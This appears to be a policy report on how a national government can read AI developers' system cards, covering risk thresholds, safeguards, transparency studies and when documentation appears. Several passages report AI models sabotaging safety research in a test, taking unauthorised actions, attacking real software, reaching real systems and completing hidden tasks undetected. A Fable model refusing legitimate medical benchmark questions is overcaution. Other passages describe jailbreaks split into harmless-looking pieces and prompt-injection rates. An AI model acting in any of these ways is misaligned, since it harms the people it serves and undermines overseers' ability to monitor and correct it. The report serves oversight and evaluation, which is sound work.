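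Among these errors, testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and dose figures that were guesses. Experts tended to catch such mistakes, while non-experts carried them forward. This is a good argument against CB-2, because a team without an expert is the least able to notice when the model is wrong. However, Anthropic says better tools and prompts partly remedy the weaknesses, though gaps in ideas and knowledge persist. Readers have to trust Anthropic's summary of how serious those gaps are. No third party checked the CB-2 conclusion, which the *Review of the CB risk determination* calls "highly concerning".

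The same uncertainty about the threshold returned with version 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2 but asked what score would have shown that it had. Graders of a new set of exercises estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, whose card came out seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's decision. But if the next model saves 30 days, a ministry will still not know whether it has reached CB-2.

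Anthropic also judges new models by comparing them with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argues that the model does not reach CB-2 because it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several of the weaknesses that kept that model below CB-2. The argument for Mythos 5.1 had itself relied on a comparison with Mythos 5. This saves repetition, but several modest improvements can add up to a large one. To check for this, a government has to compare the newest model with one from a year ago, using tests that may have changed in between.

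The gap between score and threshold is wider still in cyber security. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 known crashes in an old version of Firefox, and the model built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, up from 221 for Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic places it in Tier 1, the lower of its two cyber tiers, because Tier 2 requires a model to run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The test also left out Firefox's process sandbox and other defences, so the 98% success rate does not apply to an ordinary browser. A briefing that quoted only this rate would overstate the danger, but quoting only the tier would also mislead, because Anthropic warns that the model is "getting closer to Tier 2".

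### Safeguards and the service that people use

For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic bases its safety claim on safeguards instead. It finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1, so it assumes the model has. The safeguards include filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the weights. As a precaution, Anthropic also keeps the stricter limits on advanced biology that it introduced with Mythos 5, even though it judges that neither model reaches CB-2.

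The biological weapons chapter lists these protections but gives no failure rates. The cyber chapter has more evidence. One contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get exploits out of Fable 5.1, and found no universal jailbreak. In ten sessions its testers split an attack into pieces that looked harmless, and four sessions ended in a working exploit after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. This is not a test result, but if it is correct, Fable added little to the danger.

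Even a well-tested filter works only while it is running. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A foreign government could not have discovered the gap from a description of how the filters were supposed to work.

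A buyer also needs to check which version a score describes. Fable 5.1 passes most flagged cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic publishes cyber ability scores only for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Mythos 5.2's cyber and protein design scores in the Fable column, with small labels identifying them as Mythos scores. Most applications send flagged biology questions to Opus 5, so a Norwegian hospital laboratory that asks Fable 5.2 about a pathogen may get its answer from a less capable model than the one it paid for.

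### The companion risk report

Anthropic judges the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "low, but still not negligible". It gives no probability and refers the reader to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasons. The report covers all of Anthropic's models as of 15 July and explains how the threats, abilities and safeguards fit together. It is 186 pages long, and a new one appears every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

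The practice began with a trial in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, and rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The August report raised the rating to "low", and the 5.1 card repeats that rating.

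The change followed a series of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models got into real computer systems during tests, after an outside evaluator's faulty set-up had left them connected to the internet. UK AISI then reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its own tests. Anthropic thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because it had become less certain. That was a sensible response to surprising events, but it means that the rating depends on the company's confidence as well as on its written argument, and outsiders can examine only the argument.

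The report bases its case on eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret. The 5.1 system card updates these claims without repeating the full case. On LinuxArena, a test of completing a hidden task without detection, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic still considers the first claim about as strong as before, partly because it now uses a better model to monitor for such behaviour. An official who wants to dispute that judgment needs both documents. Even with both, the official won't see the sensitive material left out of the public version of the report, including many of Anthropic's measurements of how much AI is speeding up its own research.

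Anthropic decided to release Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. The Mythos Preview card had a section on Anthropic's release decision process, but the 5.1 card does not, so readers learn what the company decided but little about who could have objected. No test can show that a "low" risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Anthropic made that judgement for people in every country where it sells the model. The Norwegian government could accept all of Anthropic's measurements and still decide that the risk is too high.

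### Mapping the argument in the GPT-5 card

In 2026 Khuu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole argument of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. Two annotators collected 74 claims from the card about what the model could do or which threats OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out what each claim was meant to establish, and a third expert helped them settle disagreements. They arrived at 22 requirements that OpenAI had never stated as requirements, for example that GPT-5 should hallucinate less than earlier models.

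The claims were unevenly spread across the requirements. The requirement on chemical and biological abilities had 29, while fairness and support for multiple languages had one each. A Norwegian ministry would care a great deal about language support, but OpenAI gave it very little information about it. Some requirements were too vague to test. On emotional dependency, for example, OpenAI promised further research but set no standard that the model could fail.

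The researchers drew the argument for some requirements as a diagram, with a conclusion at the top, the strategies that support it below, and the evidence for each strategy at the bottom. The fairness diagram had three boxes, which held the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair, the strategy of testing it for bias, and one benchmark result as evidence. The diagram for chemical and biological abilities was much larger. OpenAI supported its biological claims with several kinds of assessment, but its chemical claims with a single threshold assessment plus the safeguards. This difference is easy to miss in the text, which discusses the two dangers together. Safeguards made up half of the evidence in the diagram, so if they failed, much of the case would fail too.

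The 22 requirements are partly the researchers' own interpretation. They worded the largest one to require that GPT-5 have "little to no" chemical or biological capability. This fits poorly with a case that relies so heavily on safeguards, which matter most when a model does have dangerous abilities. The study also covers only one card, though the researchers say the findings agree with their earlier look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

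The method takes little enough time that a small government could copy it. The meetings to agree on the claims took about ten hours over three weeks, not counting the annotators' own reading. A ministry would need to map only the few claims its decision depends on, not all 74.

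## What do system cards leave out?

A ministry that maps the argument of one system card can see which claims have little evidence, but it can easily miss what the developer never mentions. Reading several cards side by side makes gaps easier to notice. In June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were switched off because of the US export controls, a team led by Michael Riegler at Norway's CAISS compared Anthropic's card for the two models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card alone runs to more than 300 pages. The team looked at how open each developer was, how much an outsider could verify, and how the developer presented its results.

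### The Norwegian reading of the Fable 5 card

CAISS objected to benchmark results that outsiders cannot reproduce, and to how Anthropic presented results that had got worse. Simula lists three such declines. Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. It was less effective at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the model. It also handled conversations about self-harm less well. Anthropic had reported all three, but "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS considered this the clearest sign that the company had made the model look better than the evidence showed.

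The card largely supports this for prompt injection. In a test of web browsing, attackers succeeded in 6.5% of attempts against Mythos 5 with the safeguards then in use, compared with 2.0% for Mythos Preview and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to those two models at resisting attacks and mentions its record result on an outside benchmark, but leaves out the browser test. Anthropic then developed better safeguards, and no attack succeeded against them in any of the 129 scenarios. It wrote that it planned to deploy these safeguards, so a bank would still have to ask whether it had.

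Simula's article gives too little context for the "seven times" figure. UK AISI gave the model transcripts in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research, and measured how often it continued. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. Without such a start, Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research. The institute called the increase noteworthy but was unsure what it meant for real use. Someone who read only Simula's article could conclude that Mythos 5 sabotages research seven times as often in general, which nobody found. Anthropic's list of key findings mentions the tendency in a sub-point without the numbers, which appear 30 pages later.

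The criticism is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic acknowledges "some regressions" in the executive summary itself.

Anthropic also tried an unusual check on whether its chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) was complete. It gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked the model to compare them with a near-final draft. According to the model's review, the draft was fair and covered every substantive concern. This is weak evidence because the reviewer was the company's own product, and Anthropic thought the review's tone was slightly too warm. But the review also noted that Anthropic had expected some of the worse results as side effects of decisions to improve the model in other ways, and that the chapter did not give the reasons for those decisions. An official could ask Anthropic for those reasons.

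CAISS's other main concern was a hidden safeguard. In the first version of the card, dated 9 June, Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable 5's usefulness for building rival frontier models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but customers would not know when it had weakened an answer. Two days later Anthropic replaced the safeguard with one that passes such requests to an older Opus model, and corrected the card. Simula's article came out after this change but does not mention it. The episode is still a good argument for reading system cards closely, because a customer testing Fable 5 on 10 June would have seen a poor answer with no way to tell why.

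CAISS found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its model compared with rivals, and about contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. CAISS also found safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 that were comparable to those in Anthropic's card. If CAISS had read only Anthropic's card, it might have thought that an industry-wide problem was specific to Anthropic.

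### Scoring documents against a checklist

A close reading of one card takes weeks and depends on the readers' judgment. Other researchers have used checklists to try to measure omissions across many developers.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models on a 100-point checklist, with 45 points for information on safety tests and on serious risks such as help with weapons or hacking. A program searched the web for documents on each model. Three language models then labelled the information on each item as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority label counted. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

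The largest gaps concerned deception, hallucinations and child safety. Out of a possible 200 points on each topic, four for each of the 50 models, the models lost 148, 124 and 116. The exercise cost less than three dollars, so a ministry could afford to repeat it for every new model. The ministry should treat the scores as rough, though, because the paper lists 23 items in its text but 36 in its scoring table, and a language model may score a passage as detailed just because it is long.

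Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, read far fewer documents in much more depth. They examined only the benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their checklist was *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard that all three researchers had helped to write. Its criteria include how many questions a test has, how the graders worked, how testers prompted the model and how well human experts did. Two analysts scored most tests separately. All three researchers then settled the differences and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

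Even OpenAI's best-documented test met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19, and these counts include criteria that were only partly met. No report included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better but not whether it was dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the average report was probably worse. They are also old now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

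*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 developers on everything they disclose about their main model. Its 100 indicators range from the sources of the training data to the ways people use the finished model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some of the decline is real, because AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training and did not in 2025.

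Wan and colleagues found that companies published many safety test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so CAISS's concern about contamination applies well beyond Anthropic.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that almost all leading developers publish results on shared benchmarks for ability, such as programming, but few do so for safety and fairness. Most cells in the report's table of safety benchmarks are empty, according to AI News. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had one for StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Many developers use their own safety tests, so an empty cell does not mean that the developer did no safety testing. But a ministry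 cannot compare two models if their developers used different tests.

### Why the rankings disagree

xAI is near the top of the Atlas with about 80%. In the Transparency Index it shares last place with the image generator Midjourney, on 14 points. Both results can be right, because the two studies measured different things. The Index scored xAI's Grok 3, as Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed documents for the later Grok 4.1, in which xAI had written about refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses. The Atlas also gives nearly half of its points to safety topics, whereas a third of the Index's indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model. A company that publishes a thorough safety document but keeps its training data secret will do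 well in the Atlas and badly in the Index.

The results also depend on how researchers gather their information. The Atlas uses only information that is public on the web. For the Index, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and IBM, wrote reports about their own models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher, so the Index partly measures how much effort a company was willing to put into taking part.

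Two studies can reach different results for the same generation of models. The Index scored o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, whose safety reports Reed and colleagues had also read. In the Index, Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI disclosed, and more, but against STREAM, OpenAI's best-documented test scored slightly higher than Anthropic's.

For a ministry, the individual items are more useful than the totals. IBM came first in the Index with 95 points, the highest score any company has had. But the score measures openness, so a buyer who chose IBM's model because of it would not know whether the model was safe or useful. A hospital concerned about invented facts can check what each developer published about hallucinations and ignore the scores for energy use.

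### A complete report of a weak test

All these checklists measure how much a developer wrote about its tests. A developer can describe a test fully and honestly even if the test is too easy, too small or too far from real use to support the conclusion the developer draws from it.

OpenAI's report on o3 disclosed the format of one test, but readers had no way to know that the format hid a real improvement over the older o1. The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report, so the choice of format was hardly OpenAI's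 fault.

A smaller example is in the Fable 5 card, which describes in detail how Anthropic tested prompt injection when the model operates a computer. The attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario, and the card gives success rates with and without safeguards. But Anthropic used only 14 scenarios, and it warns against reading much into small differences between models. Even with a longer description, a ministry would not know whether those scenarios resemble its own work.

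A developer can also run a strong test of weapons knowledge but publish little about it for security reasons. To allow for this, Reed and colleagues still gave credit for withheld sensitive details if an outside party had vouched for them.

Poor documentation is nonetheless a serious problem because it stops readers from finding out which tests are weak. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026), co-authored by CAISS's Riegler, compiles about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of model-test combinations, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

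Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time. Differences in settings may explain much of this, but a ministry that relies on one developer's score should expect a somewhat different number from anyone else who runs the test.

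### What a national decision-maker still lacks

A government could read a long, well-documented system card and find almost nothing about its own country. Language is the most obvious gap. Anthropic's Fable 5 card states that "Output quality varies by language" and reports results on three multilingual benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge, so even a good result in Norwegian would not show whether the model can summarise a discharge letter in Nynorsk, the less common of the language's two written forms.

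Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalCards* that every report should list the languages the developer tested, because a claim of multilingual support does not establish which ones those were. When they filled in their template for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, they could list 63 languages, including Norwegian, but had no safety results to enter. CAISS has started testing Norwegian models itself, and Simula's *CAISS reports* lists an audit of the Borealis language models, but that audit does not show a ministry how an American model behaves in Norwegian.

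Developers also cannot know where people will use their models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows how this can affect a hospital. When Fable 5 answered, it was at least as accurate as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on every benchmark. On one set of medical questions with images, it scored 80.2%, compared with 62.3% and 55.0% for the older models. But it refused far more often than the older models and largely failed to attempt the tests on rare diseases and pathology images, which GPT-5 did attempt.

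In the card's executive summary, Anthropic reports very low rates of refusing harmless requests. This doesn't contradict the medical results, because the statement covers areas such as user wellbeing and bias, while the biology filters are a separate safeguard. But a pathology department that read only that sentence wouldn't expect the refusals, which matter more for its purposes than the gain in accuracy.

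The safeguards also depend on how a customer reaches the model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this hampered outside testers. The API, which companies use to build the model into their own software, refused flagged requests unless the customer had chosen to pass them on to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A bank measuring Fable 5's work on its own code has the same problem.

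The fix for self-harm conversations also depends on whether the model is used through claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, or through the API. Anthropic says it largely dealt with the worse responses by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A Norwegian health service that builds its own chatbot through the API writes its own system prompt and would not get Anthropic's fix automatically. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than through the API without a system prompt. A ministry should therefore ask for results obtained with the access route and system prompt it will use.

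Finally, the model or its safeguards may change after the developer has published the card. Mamirov and colleagues write that major updates to a model rarely lead to matching updates in its documents. The card itself can change too. Until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June, the executive summary of the Fable 5 card gave the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low", while the detailed chapter gave it as "very low". An official who had copied the summary's rating into a briefing before then would have passed on the mistake.

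### Developers that publish little or nothing

Anthropic's critics found so much to criticise partly because the company had published so much. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI had the three lowest scores in the Transparency Index, averaging 15 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks. CAISS could not have found a regression under a reassuring heading if the developer had published no results.

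Some image and video generators have especially little documentation. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) describes an audit of the public documents for 14 widely used generators. Midjourney, Pika, Luma and xAI's Grok Imagine had no public card. Among the generators with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and sexual abuse material. The other companies may have safeguards they have not described, but a regulator responsible for protecting children cannot tell from the documents whether they do.

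For open-weight models, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that a card's safety content depended much more on the developer than on the number of downloads. Many cards include a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe how it was tested or when its safety training fails. Many also omit which other models were used in training, for example to generate training data, so users cannot know whether the model has inherited another system's refusals or faults. Developers that release a model's weights may still disclose little else. In the Transparency Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

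A buyer who counts known faults will favour the developers that publish least. It is fairer for the buyer to ask about each missing result and sign only once the developer has answered. A ministry can do this when it has a contract to offer, but for a free app or a model that people have already downloaded, the government has to test for itself or decide without the answer.

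## When does safety documentation arrive relative to a model's release?

Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its safety documentation, so a ministry can't consult it on release day. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, but its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, so a buyer may have waited six weeks for the company's account of its safety tests.

A document's lag is its publication date minus the date the model first became available outside the company. A negative lag means the document came first. Because companies release models in stages, the lag depends on which stage counts as the release.

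### Choosing the start date

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. On 7 April, 42 days later, it opened the model to partner organisations and published the system card. It did not put the model on general sale, so the lag cannot be measured from a general release date.

The lag between a model's release and its card can depend on which release is counted, as Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows. On 30 September Google gave the model to vetted cyber security defenders in its Fairwind Program, which had signed up more than 650 organisations (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). The general release followed on 13 October, the same date that Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives for the card. Defenders therefore had the model for 13 days before the card was published, while everyone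 else got both on the same day.

OpenAI had done something similar with Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. It launched the tool for subscribers to its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025 and published the card on 25 February, when it extended access to cheaper plans. The order was better for most customers with GPT-6 Astra, because they could read the card before they got the model. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and gave the model to a limited set of organisations the same day. Paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

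The right date to count from depends on the decision. A ministry that wants to buy a model can count from the day it goes on sale in Norway. An agency that has to warn banks should count from the first partner access, or even from internal use, because unauthorised people may gain access to a model before it goes on sale, as happened with Mythos Preview.

The tables below measure timing from the day the developer opened the model to customers or partner organisations. This makes some companies look slightly quicker to publish documentation than they were. Anthropic, for example, let some customers test Fable 5 before its launch, so a few outsiders had the model before anyone could read its system card.

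### How long the documents took

| Model | First outside availability | Developer's card | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 at most |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
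| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 0 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 |

The figure for Grok 4 is a maximum because xAI gives only a "last updated" date, and an earlier version may exist. OpenAI added the card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card as an appendix.

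Official institutes publish on a different timetable. The British and American institutes jointly tested the two 2024 models in the next table, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

| Model | First outside availability | Institute report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | UK and US, 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | UK and US, 18 December 2024 | 13 |
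| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | UK AISI, 13 April 2026 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, 1 May 2026 | 30 at most |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AISI, 28 September 2026 | 25 |

UK AISI describes both 2024 tests as pre-deployment evaluations, but other governments could not read the results until two to four weeks after the models were released. Early testing helps the developer and the institute's own government, but it gives governments that cannot test models no advance notice unless the institute also publishes its results before release.

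*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was better timed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The assessment came out four days before that deadline, so a government could read it before attackers could download the model. But because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests, and they based their overall estimate of the model's cyber ability on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

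A few weeks' delay can mislead readers. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI's tests put it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Until CAISI's results came out on 1 May, a government relying on DeepSeek's figures would have thought the model much closer to the frontier.

### Whether practice has improved

The largest American developers now usually publish a card on the day they start selling a model. OpenAI, for example, published its GPT-5 card on release day in August 2025. The tables make the improvement look larger than it is, because the cases from early 2025 include some of the best-known late cards.

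Comparing Google's releases over time is fairer because they come from the same company. Its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks late. It released Gemini 3 to the public on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and dated the Gemini 3 Pro card the same day. Google also had a card ready for Argon's general release, but the defenders who got the model first received it before the card. California's SB 53, which requires a report at deployment, may have encouraged the change, but Google was publishing on time before the law took effect in January 2026.

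A card published on time may still not cover every version of the model released. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version. The institutes' lags show no clear trend, since the two shortest and one of the longest are all from 2026.

### Why release day can be too late

Suppose the Norwegian health ministry wants to review Fable 5.1 before hospitals use it. Anthropic dated the model's system card 1 September 2026, and it has more than 200 pages. An official who checks the claims against earlier cards might read 20 pages a day, so the reading would take two working weeks. The ministry then spends two weeks consulting hospitals and the data protection authority, and another two questioning Anthropic, drafting conditions of use and getting them signed. The review would end on 13 October, which is fast for a ministry.

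Fable 5.1 was the newest Fable model for 69 days, and the ministry spent 42 of them reviewing it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days into the review. Sol and Luna followed on day 21, the same day as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Google opened Argon to defenders on day 29 and to everyone on day 42, as the ministry finished. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

For a purchase, this is more inconvenient than dangerous. The hospitals can wait until 13 October and keep using the approved version afterwards, provided Anthropic still sells it. The ministry can also review version 5.2 faster by reading only what has changed, though it may then miss how small changes add up. The contract should require hospitals to switch versions only after such a review.

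A ministry cannot delay a restriction or a warning as easily, because people can use the model from the day it is released. If the ministry concludes on 13 October that doctors should not give Fable 5.1 patient records, some doctors may already have been doing so for six weeks.

Governments can move faster when they have to. Australia's cyber agency published advice on Mythos Preview within two days and revised it three weeks later. Acting early and revising later suits a warning about patching, but a ban on a useful hospital service is harder to justify on provisional evidence.

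A developer could not publish the whole card six weeks early. Except where noted, the results in Anthropic's Mythos Preview card are for the final version of the model with its safeguards, which did not exist when staff began using an early version in February. But a developer could announce weeks ahead which dangers it will test for and what results would stop the release. A ministry could then consult its hospitals before the card arrived.

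### What changes after publication

The card an official reads on release day may contain errors. The day after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card, it removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. It also renamed its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, so readers would not confuse it with the public ranking. Two days after the Fable 5 release, Anthropic corrected charts in that model's card that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. A wrong label could lead a buyer to results for a service it cannot use.

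OpenAI made larger changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 22 September it replaced Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had set up the test incorrectly. A hospital that relied on the original scores would have had the wrong numbers for 19 days.

On 9 September OpenAI also rewrote parts of the alignment chapter. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, and added that finding no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. An official who had read only the first version might have put more trust in the same results.

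Both companies list their corrections at the front of the card, where they are easy to find. CAISI updated its DeepSeek report after a day and the joint Kimi K3 report after 20 days, but neither page lists what changed. Google DeepMind's list of cards gives only the date of the latest update for each model. It dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, more than two months after the first version, so readers can't use the list to work out how long after the model's release the first card appeared. A ministry should therefore save its own copy of any card it cites.

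Models also change while their names stay the same. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. The launch card for such a model may therefore describe a version the company no longer sells. OpenAI also builds new products on existing models. On 29 September, it added an appendix to the Astra card covering "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A bank that had approved Astra for answering customers would have had little reason to reread the card, although an agent that works all day without supervision raises different questions.

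Google releases new versions of its smaller Flash models so often that their cards partly rely on one another. The cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card for more on known limitations and acceptable use. This saves repetition, but an official has to check whether the limitations listed for 3.6 still apply to 3.7.

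Outsiders find some problems only after the release. In its system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI published simulations in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results come from different tests and can both be correct, but a ministry that finished its review on 3 September would know only OpenAI's favourable result.

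Safety analysis can arrive months after a model's release. On 23 October, 136 days after Mythos 5 was released, UK AISI published its analysis of why the model had attacked a real software project during a test. By then, Anthropic had been offering Mythos 5.1 for seven weeks.

### Why developers delay, and the objections

Google's early explanations for missing model cards relied on the type of release. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model without a card. When Fortune (2025) asked about the missing card, Google replied on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It had still not published a card a week later. Google's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the company explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only".

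The label is a fair warning that a model may be unreliable or may be withdrawn. It doesn't make the model less dangerous to users, who arguably need the safety results more because the product is unfinished. Google had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities and limitations.

When the Gemini 2.5 Pro card did appear, it was six pages long. In the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. One long report for several similar models is easier to write and read. But Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, objected that Google might then not publish separate results for versions adapted for programming or cyber security, Fortune reported. Further training can make these versions behave very differently from the original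 model.

OpenAI said it was publishing no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. This argument is reasonable for the risk that a model will help someone with weapons, because a model weaker than those already on sale adds little danger. It is a poor argument for uses such as a bank's customer service, where a cheap, widely used model can give more people wrong answers than the most advanced one. The developer also decides for itself which of its models count as frontier.

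Google had a better reason for delaying Argon's full card. It was still strengthening the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development when it gave the model to defenders, so a full card on 30 September would have described protections that were about to change. But Riley reports that Fairwind members and Google's own teams received a version without the cyber guardrails. For them, the model's abilities mattered more than the unfinished safeguards, and Google could have published its results on those abilities first and described the safeguards two weeks later. Anthropic had published a full card for Mythos Preview in April even though only its partners could use the model.

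## What do the UK AI Security Institute's published tests add?

UK AISI's published tests add an assessment from a body that, unlike the developer that writes the system card, isn't selling the model. If the developer agrees, UK AISI can also test the model with its filters switched off. A bank regulator in Oslo who wants a second opinion on the harm a new American model could do to a bank's network will usually start with UK AISI's reports.

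### How the institute gets its models

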